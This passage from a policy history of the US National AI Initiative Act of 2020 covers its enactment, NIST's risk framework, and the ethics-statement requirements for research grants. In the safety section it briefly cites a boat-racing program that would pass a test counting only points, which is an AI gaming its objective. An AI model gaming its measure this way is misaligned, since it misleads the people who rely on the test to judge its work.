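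Trump vetoed the NDAA on December 23 for reasons unrelated to AI. The Computing Research Association's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act Inches Closer to Passage* describes two earlier veto threats, one in the summer because the bill would rename military bases that honored Confederates, and one in the fall because it did not repeal Section 230, the law that shields internet companies from most liability for what their users post. The House overrode the veto by 322 to 87 on December 28 and the Senate by 81 to 13 on January 1, 2021, both well above the required two-thirds. The Trump White House opened the new AI office on January 12, which suggests that the president did not object to that part of the bill.

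### What changed before enactment

The enacted text, in the United States Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), differs from H.R. 6216 in several ways that affected who controlled the program. The Computing Research Association thought the final text "not significantly different" from what the House had passed in July, which is fair for the funding and overall structure.

| Subject | H.R. 6216 | Enacted law |
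|---|---|---|
| Department running the advisory committee | Energy | Commerce |
| Congressional committees receiving the annual report | 2 | 15 |
| Computing for researchers | GAO study of needs | Task force to plan a shared national resource |
| NSF's program of institutes | Required | Required if Congress appropriates the money |
| Defense Department funding of institutes | Excluded | Allowed |
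| NOAA center for AI | None | Required |
| End of the Initiative | No date | January 1, 2031 |

Several of these changes look like concessions made to get the Act into the defense bill. Under H.R. 6216, the annual report would have gone only to the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. The recipients in the enacted law include the Armed Services, Intelligence, Judiciary and Appropriations Committees of both chambers. The negotiators also replaced one of the Initiative's four purposes, to "maximize the benefits" of AI for all Americans, with coordination among civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

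Other changes added subjects that Johnson's committee could not have handled alone. The advisory committee's duties grew from nine to thirteen and now included legal accountability for AI systems and their regulatory and nonregulatory oversight. The law also required a subcommittee on law enforcement to advise the president on bias, including whether police use of facial recognition needed more limits. It added civil rights and disability rights groups, which H.R. 6216 did not mention, to the organizations to be consulted.

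The negotiators removed language on voluntary standards only from the general lists of what the Initiative and the interagency committee would do, and NIST kept its own authority to support such standards. The Computing Research Association noticed the removal and guessed that the Senate Commerce Committee was planning a separate bill. The negotiators also weakened a requirement for ethics statements in grant proposals.

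The task force on computing came from a different bill. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, introduced it on June 4, 2020 with Gonzalez and Sherrill, who had both questioned witnesses at the June 2019 hearing. Tiedrich and Yoon (2020), in *Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Create National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force*, described the bill's aim as a plan for a national research cloud that would give researchers computing power and large datasets. In its *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021), Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI claimed a leading role in shaping the provision.

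### What the new bodies did

OSTP launched the National AI Initiative Office on January 12, 2021, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *National Defense Authorization Act Propels National Strategy on AI Development* reported. OSTP also had the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, an existing group of senior officials, serve as the interagency committee. The committee published its strategic plan in May 2023, about five months after the deadline. The plan kept the eight priorities from 2019 and added a ninth, on international cooperation.

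The Initiative has legal authority until 2031, and Congress still treated the Act as current law in 2026, when a House committee took up a bill to amend it. But the Act authorizes no money specifically for the Initiative's office, which relies on OSTP and on agencies willing to lend staff. A president who lost interest could therefore leave the office with little to do while the Act remained in force.

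The law called for the advisory committee's first report by January 2022, but the Commerce Department did not name the members until that April, and they reported in May 2023. Congress exempted the committee from the rule that ends most federal advisory committees after two years unless renewed, so its legal basis remained in place in 2026, although it can only advise.

NSF had begun its research institutes program before Johnson and Lucas introduced their bill. By May 2023, NSF and its partners had set up 25 institutes. NSF chose the first seven in August 2020, before the Act passed, but the Act gave the program a basis in law and let more agencies join. The institutes hold five-year awards that they can apply to extend, so whether each one continues depends on review and on its sponsor's budget.

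The National Academies published their workforce study, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, in November 2024, nearly two years late. Brynjolfsson, who had testified at the subcommittee's workforce hearing in 2019, co-chaired the panel. The delay let the panel consider ChatGPT and similar systems, which the public had barely seen when the report was due.

The computing task force had twelve members, four each from government, universities and private organizations. It delivered its final report in January 2023 and shut down within 90 days, as the law required. In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an executive order calling for a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which the task force had proposed, and NSF opened the pilot in January 2024. The next month, two House Science subcommittees examined the report and the pilot at a hearing, according to its charter, *Federal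 Science Agencies and the Promise of AI in Driving Scientific Discoveries* (House Science Committee, 2024).

Congress had still not put the resource itself into law when House members reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in 2025. The bill would create a steering subcommittee under OSTP and a management office at NSF, according to MeriTalk's *House Members Take Another Swing at CREATE AI Act*. The House Science Committee has since approved it, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026). The June 2026 text (House Science Committee Republicans, 2026) would write the resource into the 2020 Act and have NSF choose an organization to run it. Neither chamber had passed the bill when the committee approved it.

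### The case for the Act and the objections

Technology companies, universities and research groups supported H.R. 6216. House Science Committee Democrats' *H.R. 6216, National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) lists Amazon Web Services, IBM, Carnegie Mellon University and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, among the endorsers. IBM, the business software company Workday and BSA, a software trade group, praised the NIST framework, and Workday pointed out that it would be voluntary. Researchers had a more direct interest, and the Computing Research Association (2020) welcomed the institutes and resources as a "key strategic advantage" over other countries.

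McLaughlin, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made the fullest case for the bill. China's government had spent an estimated $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion on non-defense AI research in 2018, compared with the $1 billion the United States planned for 2020. NSF was turning away proposals it considered highly competitive, and the number of American graduate students in AI-related fields had not grown since 1990. The estimates for China are too uncertain to show whether the United States was behind, or by how much. The other two points don't depend on China and are a better argument for the bill.

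The main weakness in the Act's scope, as its broad support suggests, is that it imposes no duties on companies that build or sell AI. It would not have made Arkansas test its home care algorithm or given Whittaker's auditors access to a company's software. Defenders usually argue that the House Science Committee had no power to write such rules, and that regulators need good measurements first. McLaughlin expected NIST's work to "inform future legislation and regulatory actions". The argument about jurisdiction is convincing for H.R. 6216 but weaker for the enacted law, because the NDAA carried provisions from many committees. By then the main obstacle was political, since binding rules would probably have lost the Act the Republican votes it needed and some of its corporate endorsements.

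One objection is that Congress created duties without funding them. Gil and Selman had warned that new AI programs "cannot come at the expense of existing programs" for basic research, and an authorization does not prevent that. The Science Committee could not appropriate money, but its defenders can reply that a five-year schedule at least gave agencies and universities a figure to cite when they asked for funding.

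The Act was also slow to help researchers who lacked computing power, because it paid for a plan and not for computers. Planning first made sense, since someone had to decide who would own the system, who could use it, and how to protect private data. But three years passed between the Act and the pilot, and the cost of training a leading AI model rose steeply in that time, which worsened the problem the task force was meant to solve.

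## How the committee turned trustworthy and ethical AI into research policy

Johnson wanted researchers to think about ethics before they built an AI system rather than after it had harmed someone. In *Chairwoman Johnson's Opening Statement for AI Ethics Hearing*, Johnson (2019) complained that the Trump administration's executive order and research plan treated ethics as an "add-on" when they mentioned it at all. She said that companies and governments had already published many ethical principles and that the hard part was putting them into practice.

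Her examples were AI systems that discriminated by gender when showing job ads, by race in predictive policing, and by income when choosing which zip codes to offer products to. She blamed people, who could unknowingly build their own biases into a system and then train it on biased data. The same flaws could make a system diagnose patients less accurately than doctors. If so, unfair systems are often badly made, and ethics should be part of engineering.

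The complaint about the administration was only partly fair, because its plan did include ethics and safety among its research priorities. But Johnson wanted ethics to be part of all AI research and development, and researchers can easily leave a separate priority to specialists.

Baird also wanted research on ethics, but mainly because he thought American leadership depended on it. In his opening statement, published by House Science Committee Republicans, he acknowledged that AI could reinforce social and economic inequalities. He argued that Americans had to understand and trust how AI used their data, and that if the United States lost its lead, countries that "don't share our values" would drive the standards. In his written statement, included in the committee's transcript, Lucas mentioned "fair and responsible guidelines" and cited an estimate that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the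 world economy by 2030.

Both sides therefore wanted the government to study bias, worried about who would set international standards, and looked to NIST, NSF and the Energy Department to do much of the work. They differed on why ethics mattered. Johnson thought responsible development was part of leadership, while Baird presented it as a way to stay ahead. The difference would matter if a rule protected people but slowed American companies down without winning them any trust, because only Johnson's argument would still support it. Members never had to choose between the two arguments on a bill made up of research and voluntary standards.

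By September 2021 Johnson was using more of the Republicans' argument. In *US must not only lead in artificial intelligence*, an opinion article in The Hill, she called building values into technology "central to our economic competitiveness and national security". She still emphasized bias, citing discriminatory systems for predicting credit scores, health risks and job applicants' potential. But she wanted government to work with industry, and she promoted the voluntary framework that NIST was writing. Civil rights groups had just asked NIST for recommendations that would prevent agencies from adopting discriminatory AI, according to FedScoop's *US must lead in ethical application of AI*.

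### How the law describes trustworthy AI

H.R. 6216 used the word "trustworthy" throughout but never defined it. Section 301(b), as introduced in the House, left the definition to NIST, which had two years to develop a voluntary risk management framework. The framework had to include common definitions for eleven aspects of trustworthiness: explainability, transparency, safety, privacy, security, robustness, fairness, bias, ethics, validation and verification.

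The list is untidy, since bias is a fault and "ethics" could cover most of the other items. A system can also do well on some items and badly on others. For example, a lender's program might be secure, robust and easy to explain but still turn down qualified Black applicants.

The bill barred the framework from prescribing "specific solutions" or particular technology products. For example, NIST could have advised a lender to compare its error rates for different groups, but could not have required a particular method of closing any gap between them. The restriction makes some sense because methods in this field can be out of date within two years.

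The final text, now in the United States Code, adds interpretability as a twelfth aspect. It drops the ban on specific solutions but keeps the ban on requiring particular products. Because the framework is voluntary, this made little practical difference. More importantly, the law refers to mitigating risks *from* AI systems, which clearly includes harm to people. H.R. 6216 had referred to risks *to* AI systems, which taken literally means dangers such as hacking.

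Congress also gave NIST a standing mission to support standards for testing AI training data and applications for bias. This is the closest thing in the Act to the bias test suite that Clark had proposed in 2019. H.R. 6216 would have required the agency to support research on safety, privacy and auditing, and to produce datasets for AI researchers, but the enacted law only allows it to do so.

### NIST's framework in use

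NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework on January 26, 2023, less than four weeks after the deadline. It organizes the work into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital could apply them to software that decides which patients get extra care:

- **Govern:** The hospital decides who is responsible for the software and who can stop its use.
- **Map:** Staff work out whom it affects and how it could go wrong.
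- **Measure:** They test it, for example by checking whether it misses more sick patients in one racial group than in another.
- **Manage:** They fix the problem, limit how doctors use the software, or stop using it.

The framework is voluntary and does not set a passing score. If the software misses 8% of sick white patients and 12% of sick Black patients, the hospital must decide for itself whether that gap is acceptable.

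AIwire's *NIST Puts AI Risk Management on the Map with New Framework* (2023) reported that Andrew Burt, founder of a law firm specializing in AI, thought the framework had a very good chance of becoming the standard legal approach to AI risk. Some companies adopted its advice. In June 2025, Bhavin Shah, chief executive of the AI company Moveworks, told the House Oversight Committee that NIST's standards were "actually pretty good" and that his company followed many of the recommendations, according to News From The States.

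In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. An administration can do this without Congress because the statute left the definitions to NIST. The statute still requires the framework to define fairness and bias, so NIST could narrow its treatment of them but could not lawfully leave them out.

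The framework remained voluntary in 2026. In May, Democrats Ted Lieu and Don Beyer and Republican Zach Nunn introduced a bill that would require federal agencies to use it (Will, 2026, *Federal agencies would use NIST's AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill*). The 2020 Act had already set a similar requirement for the Energy Department, which had to review how it manages risk in its AI projects and, where necessary, issue policies consistent with the framework.

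### The ethics statement

The requirement for ethics statements was the part of H.R. 6216 closest to Johnson's idea of considering ethics at the earliest stage. Clark had suggested in 2019 that the government screen research grants for ethical problems. The bill gave NSF and the Energy Department 18 months to require an ethics statement in funding proposals. It suggested that applicants describe the research's benefits, any "foreseeable or quantifiable risks to society", and ways to reduce those risks.

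Suppose a university team wants NSF to fund software that recognizes faces in blurry video. In its statement, the team might say that the work could help find missing children, but could also help a government track protesters or lead police to arrest the wrong person. The team might promise to test the software on people with a range of skin tones and to restrict who can download it. Peer reviewers could comment on the plan, and NSF's director would decide how much it should affect the award.

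Existing reviews would probably miss most of this. Universities already review research on human subjects, but federal rules direct reviewers to consider risks to the people in the study, not the long-range effects that applying the findings could have on people outside it, such as the protesters.

Congress removed the requirement before it passed the Act. The final text, in the United States Code, keeps Congress's opinion that some risks may be apparent at the basic research stage. But it requires the two agencies only to report on options for an ethics or risk statement, within six months of a National Academies study on responsible computing research. The Academies published that study in 2022.

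That August, Congress revived the requirement for NSF in the CHIPS and Science Act, a law best known for subsidizing computer chip factories. Section 10343, the research-ethics provision, is in the part of the law named after an NSF bill that Johnson introduced in 2021. It directly follows the section on NSF's existing review of social benefits, titled *Broader impacts* in the United States Code. The provision covers all research NSF funds, not just AI. The table compares the three versions.

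| | H.R. 6216 | National AI Initiative Act | CHIPS and Science Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies | NSF and Energy | NSF and Energy | NSF |
| What they must do | Require a statement | Report on options | Require applicants to address ethical and societal considerations |
| Deadline | 18 months after enactment | 6 months after the study | August 9, 2024 |
| Proposals affected | Any proposal for funding | None | Those where the considerations apply |
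| Effect on awards | Agency head decides | None | NSF director decides |

The 2022 law also allows applicants to state that they see no readily foreseeable ethical, social, safety or security implications. A mathematician proposing a proof about prime numbers therefore does not have to come up with unlikely risks. But the face recognition team could make the same one-sentence statement and skip any further discussion of risks, unless a reviewer objected.

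David Guston, who had directed an NSF-funded center on nanotechnology and society at Arizona State University, thought the section was historic. In *Making the Most of the "Ethical and Societal Considerations"*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in May 2023, he wrote that Congress had never before asked NSF to address such questions across everything it funds. But he worried that NSF might repeat the mistakes of its broader impacts test, which asks applicants how their work will benefit society. He cited the philosopher Adam Briggle, who had argued that the test treated all impacts as positive and changed nothing about science itself.

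Guston also thought conventional risk assessment predicted social harm poorly. He recommended involving the public and studying several plausible futures for a technology, methods his own center had helped develop. His doubt is a serious problem for ethics statements, because scientists starting a project often don't know how others will use their results. But the harms in Johnson's examples were not hard to foresee. Anyone building software to screen job applicants can predict that it might discriminate.

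NSF missed Congress's deadline for the new instructions. On August 27, 2024, 18 days after the deadline, it published its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* (2024). NSF asked the public seven questions about how to carry out the section, including how to fit ethics into its proposal instructions and what difficulties that might cause. It accepted answers until December 13, four months after the deadline.

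The section also called for grants to study the ethical effects of NSF-funded research and ways to reduce harm, and there was more progress on this. Through its program on the responsible design of technology, NSF awarded more than $18 million to 44 teams, or roughly $400,000 each. These projects can develop better methods, but they don't require anything of the thousands of other researchers who apply to NSF. NSF has archived its solicitation for a separate program, *Ethical and Responsible Research (ER2)*.

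NSF has been revising its proposal guide for other reasons. It postponed a planned 2026 edition while the White House budget office rewrote government-wide grant rules, according to UCSF's *NSF PAPPG Supplement 26-2* (2026), and amended the 2024 edition instead. In June 2026 it released a draft replacement. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) describes new rules on research security, dangerous experiments on pathogens, and review of awards by senior leaders. Neither that account nor University of Michigan's *NSF Releases Request for Information Regarding Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures* (2026) mentions an ethics statement, though both cover only selected changes. NSF stopped taking comments on August 24, 2026, and the text was still a draft that September, when Neely (2026) wrote about it in *FASEB Urges NSF to Revise Draft Financial Assistance Guidance*.

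### Safety, marginalized groups and artificial general intelligence

H.R. 6216 also named subjects for AI research, and the final law kept some of them.

| Subject | H.R. 6216 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, robustness and control | Required for Energy and NIST, suggested for NSF | Required for Energy, optional for NIST |
| Ways to measure and reduce bias | Required for Energy, suggested for NSF | Required for Energy; NIST must support testing standards |
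| Effects on marginalized groups | Suggested for NSF | Not named |
| Forecasts of AI's capabilities and effects | Suggested for NSF | Not named |
| Progress toward artificial general intelligence | Advisory committee | Advisory committee |

The bill referred to safety research as "assurance, verification, validation, security, and control". Verification usually means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification matches what people need. Clark's boat-racing program shows why researchers need both, since it would have passed a test that only counted points. The Act does not define control, but researchers generally use the word for people's ability to direct or stop a system.

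Most of the cuts came from NSF's list of research areas. Congress replaced ten detailed entries with a general instruction to support AI research, including work that contributes to trustworthy systems. The original list was only a suggestion, so NSF lost no authority and can still fund a study of how an algorithm affects poor families or a forecast of what AI will do in five years. But the agency no longer has the list as a reason to choose those subjects over others, and researchers can no longer cite it when they apply for funding.

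Congress made up for some of this elsewhere. It added bias to the subjects the government's AI strategic plan must cover. It also created fellowships of up to a year for professors of ethics, law and social science to learn about AI and start projects with people who build it. In 2022 it let NIST set up test facilities to study how AI systems fail, malfunction or come under attack.

The Act requires the national advisory committee to advise the president on the state of AI science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence". It does not define the term, require a forecast, or specify a response to rapid progress. But Congress kept the clause in negotiations that cut forecasting from NSF's list, and this gave the president's advisers a reason to raise the subject when many people still considered it science fiction.

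### Can voluntary measures hold companies to account?

NIST's framework is voluntary, so a company can find that its product fails on every aspect of trustworthiness and still sell it. Whittaker had raised the same problem in 2019 with the principles companies wrote for themselves. Research grants have the same limit, because a study showing that an algorithm discriminates does not force its owner to fix it.

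At the committee's 2022 hearing on AI risk, Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce argued for keeping AI governance flexible and voluntary, and said that concern about risks should not dampen innovation. Johnson saw research policy as only part of the answer. When the White House published its nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, she praised it in a House Science Committee statement as a critical step toward protecting civil rights. She also credited the 2020 Act with laying the "technical and ethical foundations" for trustworthy AI.

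The House Science Committee had power over the grants that NSF and the Energy Department award, although, as its defenders point out, it could not regulate companies. Its own bill required ethics statements, which would have placed a real duty on grant recipients. Congress reduced that requirement to a report in 2020. The committee's limited jurisdiction can't explain the change, since its bill had included the requirement. It also can't explain why NSF missed its deadline after Congress restored the requirement in 2022.

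Their better argument is that measurement must come before rules. Suppose Congress banned unfair lending algorithms. A program that was right about 90% of men and 90% of women could still be unfair if most of its mistakes about men were loans to people who would not repay, while most of its mistakes about women were refusals of people who would. Regulators would have to decide which errors to count, and lenders would need to know how to count them, which is work NIST is well suited to do.

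But this argument applies only to rules that depend on a measurement. The disclosure and independent audits that Whittaker wanted don't need an agreed definition of fairness, and auditors would have produced some of the data that NIST lacked. Legal Aid of Arkansas audited the state's home care algorithm without waiting for a federal standard.

Voluntary guidance can also gain legal force later. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gave companies a defense against some claims if they had substantially complied with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. The bill from Lieu, Nunn and Beyer would go further by requiring federal agencies to follow NIST's main framework. These examples support the committee's decision to start with NIST, but in both cases other legislators had to write the binding provisions.
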